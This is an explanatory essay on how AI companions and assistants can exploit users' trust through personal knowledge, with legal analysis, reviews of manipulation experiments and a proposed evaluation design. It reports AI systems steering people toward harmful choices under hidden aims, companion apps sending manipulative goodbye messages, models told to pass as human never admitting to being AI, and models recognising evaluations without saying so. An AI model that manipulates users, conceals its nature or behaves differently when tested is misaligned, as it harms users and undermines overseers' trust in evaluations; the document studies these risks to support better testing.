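*The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) examines that conflict between comfort and profit. It describes a situation in which people trust an AI that appears supportive while it pursues goals at odds with their own. Erickson groups the resulting harms into covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging, and surveillance. Users have to confide in the AI to benefit from it as a confidant, but doing so gives the company more information to use.

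Companion apps are the clearest example. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) argues that these apps turn intimacy into a product, since users can form deep attachments to a partner that can never truly return them. *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) describes a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and other researchers, which found that many apps responded to users' goodbyes with emotionally manipulative messages. These messages increased users' activity after saying goodbye by up to 14-fold, though the usual increase was smaller, and people may stay to argue as well as to be comforted. The breakup message is invented, but it only combines a manipulative farewell with a memory feature, and companion apps could easily have both.

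One objection to Erickson's idea is that nearly everyone who helps us has other motives. The nurse earns a salary, and a bookseller who remembers a customer's taste hopes to sell her a book. A conflict of interest becomes serious when it changes what someone says. If the bookseller sometimes tells the customer, "You won't like this one," she has some evidence that the hope of a sale hasn't changed the bookseller's advice.

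*The Illusion of Friendship* suggests a different objection. If an AI can't be a true friend, then even one that served its user perfectly would be a fake friend, whatever the company's goals. This objection suggests explaining to users what AI is, whereas an objection to the company's goals suggests changing how companies make money. Explanations won't be enough if CDT's researchers are right that rapport affects even people who know they are talking to a machine.

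A warm manner does more than memory to make people feel close to an AI. Deleting the memories of an AI that poses as a friend would therefore leave much of its appeal intact, though users would no longer go through a breakup with it.

### Four questions to ask

Barnhill has suggested that for many practical purposes, people don't need to agree on a definition of manipulation. They can pick out the feature of an influence that seems suspicious and ask whether that feature is a problem. The theories above suggest four questions about any use of personal knowledge:

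- **Source:** Does the person know how the speaker learned the fact?
- **Permission:** May the speaker use it for this purpose?
- **Interest:** Whose interest does the request serve?
- **Disclosure:** Would the person's trust survive if they knew everything, including why the speaker mentioned the fact?

The question about source comes from the concern with hidden influence, the one about permission from contextual integrity, and the one about interest from the fake friend dilemma. Disclosure is a test for the false beliefs that worry Noggle. It also covers Klenk's concern, because a full disclosure would include how the speaker chose what to say.

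| Case | Source | Permission | Interest | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse recalls a fear of needles | Known | Yes, for care | The patient's | Trust survives |
| An assistant remembers an allergy when it suggests a recipe | Known, if the user told it | Yes | The user's | Trust survives |
| A seller has read the buyer's profile | Unknown unless he says so | Doubtful | Mainly the seller's | Depends on what he pretended |
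| A medium has looked up the client | Unknown | No | Mainly the medium's | Trust collapses |
| A companion app mentions a breakup when the user cancels | Known | Doubtful | Mainly the company's | May survive |

The answers change if the nurse uses the same easy manner to sell her patient a vitamin supplement. The patient told the nurse about her fear so that she could get through a blood test, and the sale would mainly benefit the nurse.

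A user with a gluten allergy who typed "no gluten" into the settings knows why the assistant avoids bread. Andriella and colleagues call this customisation, because the user makes the change and the system doesn't have to infer it. If the assistant inferred the allergy from her shopping emails, it should say so, since she may have been buying for a guest. If a food company paid for its gluten-free pasta to appear first, the recipe would still be safe, but the recommendation would also serve the company.

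Suppose a car dealer has seen a buyer's baby photo online. He could say, "I saw on your page that you've had a baby, so you might want to look at the back seats." The buyer may find this intrusive, but he knows where the dealer learned about the baby and can judge the back seats for himself. If the dealer instead pretends to have a newborn too, the buyer trusts him as a fellow parent. That trust would end as soon as the buyer learned the truth, even if the car suited him.

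A medium who does a hot reading, looking up a widow's husband online and then giving her his nickname, fails on source, permission and disclosure. The session may comfort her, so it is not simply against her interests, but she probably wouldn't have paid for it if she had known about the search. A cold reader gets the nickname from the widow herself, but her trust still depends on not noticing that she supplied it. A stage mentalist can use the same methods without exploiting anybody if the audience has come to see tricks.

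**The companion app.** The man knows how the app learned about Anna. He might read a full explanation of how the company chose the message and stay anyway, because he is lonely and fond of the app. The message's purpose counts against it. It gives him no information about whether the subscription is worth the money, and it uses what hurts him most to delay a decision he has already made.

### When the questions conflict

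The companion app shows that a person can know the source of a fact and still be exploited with it. It's also possible to use a fact without revealing its source and not exploit anyone. Suppose a daughter privately tells her mother's doctor that her mother has been falling at home, and the doctor then asks the mother about her balance without saying why. The mother might be annoyed to learn the source, but the question is entirely for her benefit. Few people would call it exploitation, though the doctor should probably tell her in the end, with the daughter's agreement.

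However, even well-intentioned manipulation can be objectionable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has freely decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, so a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. This seems justified on the whole, but helping her without manipulation would still have been better. Similarly, an assistant that secretly used a user's fear of his father's illness to make him exercise would benefit his health, but it would still owe him an explanation.

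Permission can conflict with a person's interests when they have agreed to more than they realised. A user may have accepted terms that let an app use his conversations "to improve his experience". Those terms might formally permit the company to mention his breakup, even if he didn't expect that when he confided in the app. A strict reading of permission would also stop an assistant from warning him about a medicine if he had mentioned his allergy only while discussing a recipe.

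The disclosure question is the least reliable. People can reject something harmless because it feels creepy, or accept something harmful because they are attached to whoever is doing it. The man may be willing to stay because months of messages were designed to make leaving painful. Someone who asks whether his trust would survive disclosure therefore also needs to ask whether it should, which brings back the question of interest.

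For requests, the person's interest should usually count most, because exploitation means getting people to accept what they would rightly refuse. One practical check, based on Klenk's idea, is whether the same system would use the same fact to recommend the opposite when that was better for the person. For example, when a user cancels an app for quitting cannabis after a bad week, the app might say, "In March you told me you tend to give up just after a relapse. Would you like to pause instead?" This resembles the companion app's message, but here the fact is relevant to the decision, and the user may well have mentioned it for this purpose. If the app also tells users who have stopped smoking that they no longer need it, that is good evidence that its message isn't just meant to protect income.

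A company might reply that every cancellation screen needs some wording, and that any wording will influence people. Defenders of "nudges" (small changes to how a choice is presented) sometimes argue like this. The encyclopedia responds with the example of a crowded train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but a man still isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door on purpose.

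### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, includes a test close to the disclosure question. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable revealing how it is influencing someone, or would expect the person to be upset on finding out, that is a warning sign of manipulation. Anthropic also wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a trusted friend who does them good, not out of compulsion. It lets businesses change much of Claude's behaviour in their products, but not use Claude to manipulate users psychologically against those users' interests. The breakup message would be hard to reconcile with this.

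OpenAI takes a more general approach. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values that include honesty, human agency and care. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation and treats instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people want. By that standard, a man who presses "cancel" has shown fairly clearly that he wants to cancel.

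Both documents describe how a company wants its models to behave, but the models may not behave that way. The documents also don't bind a companion app that runs on another company's model, or one whose marketing department writes its cancellation messages.

### Which laws would reach a true but exploitative message?

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, seems the most relevant law. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines distinguish such techniques from lawful persuasion.

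The ban probably wouldn't cover the breakup message, because another month's subscription is hardly significant harm. It might apply if the app kept a suicidal user away from help or gradually took his savings. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. A recent breakup doesn't clearly fit any of these.

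European data-protection law deals better with where personal information came from and whether its use was permitted. Under the GDPR, organisations must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not use it in ways incompatible with them. If an organisation got the data from somewhere other than the person it describes, that person has a right to ask where. These rules could apply to a car company that systematically collects buyers' profiles. They could also apply to the companion app, if a regulator decided that users who confide for comfort haven't agreed to let the company use their words to stop them leaving. But the app's company would argue that personalised messages are the service it promised.

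California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. Operators also have extra duties towards children, such as reminding them to take breaks. But the law does little to protect adults who know their companion is an AI from an app that uses personal details to gain their trust.

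In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services that come much closer. They would forbid providers from setting "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions. Emotional companionship services would also have to give users an easy way to leave and could not obstruct them, so the draft could apply to the breakup message even though every fact in it is true.

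The EU law that best fits the case may be the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which doesn't mention AI. It prohibits aggressive selling, and it also protects a consumer's decision to end a contract. To decide whether a practice is aggressive, courts consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. It makes no difference whether the trader described the misfortune accurately. The man would still have to show that his breakup was serious enough and that the message was likely to change what an average consumer in his position would do.

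## How can an evaluation tell rapport from exploitation?

An evaluation can tell rapport from exploitation by checking what people agree to once an AI seems to know them. Rapport should help them accept good advice without making them more likely to accept bad advice, while exploitation gets them to agree to things they should refuse. Researchers have tested whether AI can steer people into bad choices, but none of the main tests isolates the effect of an AI openly showing what it knows about a person.

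### Why reading the messages isn't enough

Gressel and colleagues, who ran the week-long romance-scam simulation, also tested whether content filters would catch such scams. They thought it unethical to send real victims' chats to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 seven-day dialogues. In these, a scammer flattered the victim, invented a troubled past, hinted at wealth and talked about a future together. Three experts on romance scams checked a random 40% of the dialogues for realism.

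The filters examined one message at a time, and a dialogue counted as flagged if any message in it was flagged. The table shows the share of dialogues each filter flagged.

| Type of dialogue | Meta's Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's Moderation API | Google's Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance scam | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

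The filters detected none of the romance scams, and every flag they raised was a mistake. For example, OpenAI's filter classified an affectionate remark about the victim's awkwardness as harassment.

OpenAI's and Google's filters mainly look for abuse, so it isn't surprising that they missed every kind of scam. Llama Guard's failure on the romance scams is more informative because it caught nearly all the tax scams, in which the scammer made urgent threats. The romance dialogues ended before the scammer asked for money, so no single message gave the fraud away.

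A newer model that read the whole week of messages at once might do better, but a devoted new friend could have written many of them. A fraudster can ask "How did your mum's appointment go?" to gain trust, using the same words a friend would use out of kindness, so an evaluator also needs to know what the speaker is trying to achieve.

Asking an AI whether it is exploiting a user's trust isn't a reliable test. Gressel and colleagues told three models to pass as human, then asked each one five questions, such as "Are you an AI?", 20 times each. None admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 attempts. A model that conceals being an AI when told to might also conceal a sales target.

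### What hidden aims do to people's choices

Researchers can get around this problem by giving the AI a secret aim and watching what people choose. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this with 233 people and GPT-4o. Participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. One harmful tracker, for instance, was cheap to buy but needed a subscription that eventually took it over budget.

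Participants rated the options, discussed them with the AI for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One version of the AI tried to help. Another had secret instructions to steer people towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option or to the best one.

| Version of the AI | Purchases: to a harmful option | Purchases: to the best option | Emotional problems: to a harmful option | Emotional problems: to the best option |
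|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to help | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful purchases: 35.8% for the helpful AI and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden aim.)

The list of tactics made almost no difference to these choices, so an evaluation that checks only for well-known tactics could miss a lot of harm. Satisfaction surveys could miss it too, since for purchases, 87% of people found the AI with the hidden aim helpful, compared with 98% for the AI that was trying to help. Even the helpful AI left many people with a worse choice than they started with, so a test needs a baseline for ordinary mistakes.

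Sabour's experiment can't show what personal knowledge contributed, because all three versions of the AI had access to the participants' personality traits. The problems were also an imaginary user's, so the AI had little reason to talk about the participant's own life.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) varied whether the AI had personal information about the user. Its 1,035 participants asked GPT-4o an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. For about half of them, the AI had information about their job, hobbies, personality and values. The AI also had a harmful hidden aim, a beneficial one or none. If someone said they were lonely, the harmful version encouraged them to rely on the AI, while the beneficial version encouraged them to find support from other people.

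When the AI had a harmful aim, it moved people's beliefs by about 10 points out of 100 in the intended direction, whether it had a profile (10.4 points) or not (9.7). A profile may still help a little, since the experiment rules out only a benefit of more than about five points. When the AI had a beneficial aim, it hardly moved people's beliefs, perhaps because many already agreed.

The AI could mention what it knew or use it silently, and Shen and colleagues didn't separate the two. They also measured beliefs instead of decisions. Someone may come to believe that paid mental health tools work better than free ones without buying one. It also isn't always clear that the new belief is wrong. One belief they measured, that AI can provide emotional or mental health support, is at least partly true.

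### Why counting tactics doesn't measure harm

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its plan for managing severe risks from its most capable models. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) announced new test results in March 2026. Canfer Akbulut, who had also led the five-day experiment on relationship advice, was one of the lead researchers.

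*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how often a model tries to manipulate people from how often it changes what they think or do. The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, or read information cards instead. The researchers told the model to argue for one side. They also told some versions to use manipulative tactics and others not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by giving up part of a promised bonus to support a campaign.

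Another model checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they hadn't. But the two versions didn't differ significantly in how well they changed people's views or behaviour on public policy. On investments, the more manipulative version was better at strengthening views that people already leaned towards, but not at reversing them or getting people to invest their bonus.

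The eight tactics don't include displaying personal knowledge. The companion app's message about Anna might count as an appeal to guilt, but "since you look after your mother" wouldn't match any of the eight. Most of the choices also had no clearly wrong answer, as the model might argue for a policy with one person and against it with the next. The evaluation therefore measures influence well, but it can't show whether people agreed to something they should have refused.

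Participants in India responded differently from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company can't test a product in one country and assume that the results hold elsewhere.

Shen and colleagues also found that manipulative language is a poor predictor of how much people's beliefs change. They scored all their conversations using four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Only one of the nine resulting scores was significantly related to belief change, and it accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Models did better when asked to predict each person's new belief, but their predictions still accounted for only about 15% to 21% of the variation in how much beliefs changed.

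### What tests of companions and dark patterns cover

Other researchers look for dark patterns, meaning designs that benefit a company at its users' expense. *DarkBench* (2025) tests language models for several of these, such as favouring the developer's own brand, trying to keep users talking and claiming human qualities. It examines replies to single prompts, so it doesn't cover familiarity that builds up over weeks.

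Studies of companion apps address the problem more directly. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) evaluates the apps' design and features. De Freitas's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) focuses on farewells, when a user tries to leave. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) proposes the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, leading them to serve the product's interests instead of their own.

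That definition fits the message about Anna very well. But to apply it, an evaluator has to know whose interests the message serves, which is hard to judge from the message alone. These studies can identify a suspicious message, but they don't show how much of its influence comes from the personal detail, because none of them compares an app that openly mentions what it knows with an otherwise identical app that doesn't.

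### A proposed experiment

This reference proposes an evaluation design that nobody has run. It would vary how an assistant uses personal knowledge and whether the assistant's request is good or bad for the user.

Suppose Ruth takes part. In a survey on Monday, she writes that she looks after her mother. On Thursday, she discusses her household budget with an assistant, which suggests that she apply for a carer's benefit. It uses one of five versions of the advice:

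| Version | What the assistant does | What it might say before the request |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge | Gives a general argument | "Many people miss out on money they could claim." |
| Silent | Chooses an argument to suit her, without saying why | "Help with the cost of care can make a big difference." |
| Displayed with its source | Uses the same argument and says how it knows | "You wrote in Monday's survey that you look after your mother. Help with the cost of care can make a big difference." |
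| Displayed without its source | Uses the same argument and mentions only the fact | "You look after your mother. Help with the cost of care can make a big difference." |
| Faked | Adds a Barnum statement to the general argument | "You often put other people first. Many people miss out on money they could claim." |

Half of the participants would get a request that is in their interest, such as filling in the free official form, and the other half would get one that is against their interest, such as paying a company £30 to fill in the same form. The researchers would randomly assign people to ten groups, one for each combination of the five versions and two kinds of request.

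The requests need to have clear answers, or the researchers would only be measuring whether people share their opinions. For example, paying for a free form is clearly a bad deal if the paid service adds nothing. Requiring clear answers rules out harder cases, such as whether a lonely man should keep his companion app, but an assistant that gets people to accept plainly bad deals would be a worry in those cases too.

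### What the comparisons would show

If people accept more requests from the version that silently uses personal knowledge than from the version without it, then the knowledge helps the assistant choose better arguments. The silent version makes the same argument as the version that states its source, so a difference in acceptance between those two would come from showing people the knowledge. The investment experiment couldn't isolate that effect.

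An evaluation can also test whether leaving out the source of a personal detail makes people more likely to accept the bad request. Suppose 50% accept when the assistant mentions a detail like Ruth's without saying where it came from, but only 35% do when it adds "you wrote in Monday's survey". The extra 15 percentage points depended on people not knowing, or not thinking about, the source. They may have thought the assistant understood them better than it did, as clients do with a hot reader.

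Comparing faked personal details with real ones shows whether an AI can earn trust just by seeming to know someone. If the faked details work as well, privacy rules would do little to protect people from this kind of exploitation.

Each of these comparisons matters for both good and bad requests. If people accept more good requests but no more bad ones when the assistant shows it knows a personal detail, that looks like rapport. If acceptance of both rises about equally, people have become easier to persuade, and whoever controls the assistant can exploit that.

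The researchers could also add a second stage, in which the assistant would tell some of the people who hadn't heard the source where it got the fact, then let them change their decisions. This would directly test the disclosure question, whether someone's trust would survive knowing everything. Some people may change their minds just because they're asked twice, so another group should get the second chance without hearing the source.

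People may not mind being told that a fact about them came from a survey, since they filled it in themselves. The results might be quite different if the assistant had found the same fact in an old email. Researchers could test this with volunteers who agree in advance to connect an account.

### A score for good and bad advice

A simple score is the percentage of people who accept good requests minus the percentage who accept bad ones. Medical researchers use the same subtraction to judge a diagnostic test: the share of ill people it correctly flags minus the share of healthy people it wrongly flags. The figures below are invented to show how the score works.

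| | Accept good requests | Accept bad requests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with no personal knowledge | 70% | 30% | 40 |
| System A | 80% | 28% | 52 |
| System B | 80% | 55% | 25 |

Both systems persuade more people than the baseline to take good advice. If a company tested only good advice, it would find them equally successful. If it counted every "yes" as a sign of trust, it would prefer System B, because more people do what System B suggests. The score shows that System A's users have become better at telling good requests from bad ones, while System B's users have become worse.

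The two percentages should always appear beside the score, because very different systems can get the same score. A system scores 40 if its users accept every good request and 60% of bad ones, or if they accept 40% of good requests and no bad ones.

The score also treats a missed benefit as equal to a loss, which it often isn't. Suppose accepting a good request gains someone £50 and accepting a bad one costs them £200. Over 100 good and 100 bad requests, users of System A would have a net loss of £1,600, compared with £2,500 at the baseline and £7,000 with System B. System A is still the best of the three, but its users would have been better off refusing every request.

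### Why a good score doesn't excuse deception

Suppose System A got its 52 by telling Ruth that it was a woman whose mother had dementia. Ruth might claim her benefit sooner and turn down the paid service, but she'd still have good reason to be angry when she found out it had lied. The score would miss this because it measures only what people accept, not how the assistant persuaded them.

Akbulut and colleagues similarly distinguish harm from the process of manipulation from harm from its outcome. They argue that manipulation always does the first kind of harm, even if the outcome is good, because it undermines people's ability to reason about their own choices.

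The method also matters in practice, because a false story about a sick mother would make Ruth trust the assistant whatever it recommended. If its owners later decided to sell the £30 service, the same story would help them do it, and a score from before the change would not reflect that risk. An evaluation should therefore test honesty separately and fail any assistant that invents a shared experience or lies about where it learned something, however well its users choose.

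### How many people it would take

Small experiments can easily miss differences that matter. Suppose 30% of people accept a bad request from an assistant that shows no personal knowledge, and 40% accept it from one that does. Researchers usually want at least 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the difference is real. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of people needed in each group is

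(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.60) ÷ (0.40 − 0.30)² = 7.84 × 0.45 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 353.

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle part reflects how much the results would vary by chance, and the last part is the squared difference.

Ten groups of about 350 people would total about 3,500. Shen's experiment had about 170 people in each group and Sabour's about 40, although Sabour's participants each made several decisions. Smaller effects require much larger groups, so detecting a difference between 30% and 35% would take nearly 1,400 people per group. Most experiments on personalisation have found small effects or none.

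Comparing two scores takes more people than comparing two percentages, because each score combines two uncertain figures. To show that System A's score of 52 is really higher than the baseline's 40, researchers would need about 430 people in each of four groups. They should also decide in advance which comparisons matter most, because an experiment with ten groups allows 45 pairwise comparisons, and a couple would probably look significant by chance.

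### Do warnings help people choose?

The same score would help judge attempts to protect people. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat window that points out manipulation as it happens. It labels suspicious messages, highlights the wording, explains the tactic and says what the AI may be trying to achieve. In early interviews with 12 people, hardly anyone used a detailed panel beside the chat, so the researchers replaced it with a simpler summary.

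They then had 488 people ask an AI with a harmful hidden aim for advice. Those who saw the warnings shifted their beliefs towards the AI's aim 78% less than those who didn't, and rightly rated the AI as less ethical, less reliable and less well-intentioned.

This is a large effect, but every participant was talking to a manipulative AI, so refusing to believe anything it said would have worked perfectly. The experiment can't show whether people became better judges of advice or just more suspicious. Smith and colleagues warn about encouraging indiscriminate distrust.

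Suppose a warning reduced people's acceptance of System B's bad requests from 55% to 20%, but also reduced their acceptance of its good ones from 80% to 45%. The score would still be 25. People would lose less to bad offers, but they would also turn down a lot of useful help. To find out whether this happens, researchers would need to show warnings, including a few false alarms, to some people whose assistant is honest.

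The researchers also knew their AI's aim because they had set it. In ordinary use, a warning tool might have to infer the aim from the conversation, which the content filters failed to do.

### Following people for months

Evaluating a single conversation can't show the effects of months of familiarity. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) calls the failure to study these effects "trajectory neglect". In its example, someone keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply may be sympathetic and reasonable, but over many conversations the assistant may learn which explanations the person likes and repeat them until the person finds it hard to consider others.

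Their paper is an argument based on research into social media and reports no new experiment, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But it does identify a real gap. A company that finds no bad replies in a sample still needs other evidence before it can say that using its product for a year is safe. In the four-week experiment on warmth, for instance, a test on the first day would have missed people's growing sadness about saying goodbye.

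Long-term effects are hard to learn about just by watching existing users. If people who use a companion app every day are lonely, the app may have made them lonely, or they may have started using it because they already were. Researchers can separate these explanations by randomly assigning users an assistant with or without memory.

The proposed experiment could follow people for three months and give each person one bad request, in a randomly chosen week. Anyone who received one every week would soon stop trusting the assistant. If 30% of the people asked in the first week accept, and 45% of those asked in the twelfth, familiarity has probably made people less careful. The researchers would also need to track who drops out, since those who stay may be the ones who like the assistant most.

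Evaluations should also measure whether people still ask their friends for advice and whether they can stop using the assistant when they want to. Li and colleagues point out that averages can hide opposite effects. In one study of teenagers, social media use went with feeling better for some and worse for others. A companion might likewise help most of its users while making a few very dependent on it, so researchers should look at how each person changes. But they shouldn't treat every change as harm, because an assistant might also help someone grow more confident.

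### Can simulated users replace people?

An experiment with thousands of people is slow and expensive, so for some questions researchers can have a second AI play the user instead. Simulated users can have thousands of conversations with an assistant overnight, and researchers can then count how often the assistant mentions a personal detail without saying where it got it, or recommends a paid service over a free one.

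They are much less useful for finding out whether real people would agree. In Shen's experiment, models predicted belief change better than chance but left most of the variation unexplained. Some models overestimated how much people would change their minds, while GPT-4o underestimated it. Giving the models people's personal details didn't consistently improve the predictions.

Simulated users can also change how the assistant behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative tactics more often in simulated conversations than in real ones, probably because simulated users responded differently. It would be sensible to use simulated users to find problems, then test the most worrying ones with real people.

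### Testing exploitation without exploiting anyone

Any such experiment has to tempt people with something bad for them. Sabour, Shen and Akbulut and their colleagues each had approval from an ethics committee, hid the AI's aim from participants, and explained it afterwards. Akbulut's team also used fictional charities, funds and supplements, and quizzed participants to check that they had understood the explanation.

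To protect participants, Sabour and colleagues excluded people with mental or physical health conditions, and Shen and colleagues avoided high-stakes topics. Both decisions were reasonable, but they mean the experiments may understate the harm in real life. Someone who turns to a companion app after a breakup may be more vulnerable than the people in these experiments.

The proposed experiment could use play money or refund any losses, and use only details that participants gave for the study. Afterwards, the researchers should tell participants which request was bad and why they received it. They should also tell those who got the faked version that the description would fit almost anybody, or those participants might keep believing that the assistant understood them unusually well. In a three-month study, the researchers would also need to plan how to end it, because some participants may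 have grown attached. Gressel and colleagues kept their simulation to a week partly for this reason.

### Models that recognise a test

In the proposed experiment, the researchers decide what the assistant says, so the experiment can show how people react even if the model detects that it is being tested. Such detection is a problem when an evaluator wants to know how a real product behaves without a script. A model that detects the test might carefully mention its sources and recommend the free form, then act differently with customers.

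The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that this makes safety testing before release less reliable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) says that pre-release tests also indicate a weakening of several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor. A model may recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

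Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The tests involved AI agents that met a warning or restriction during a long task. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect from models that behave well only when they recognise a test.

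Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its performance. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation did, and performance moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. The results suggest that evaluators should worry most about whether a model can guess a test's purpose, although these tests did not involve conversations about personal matters. The purpose might be fairly obvious in a budget conversation where one odd £30 offer follows a remark about the user's mother.

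Evaluators could better hide the purpose of a test by mixing the requests they want to study with many ordinary ones. They could also compare the results with conversations donated by users, as 80 users did for the study of ChatGPT's memory. If an assistant always gives its sources in tests but rarely does in donated chats, the chats are the better guide to what users experience.

Companies hold some evidence that no outside test can supply. A regulator could ask the companion app's owners which cancellation messages they tried, why they kept the one about Anna, and whether they measured anything besides how many people stayed.
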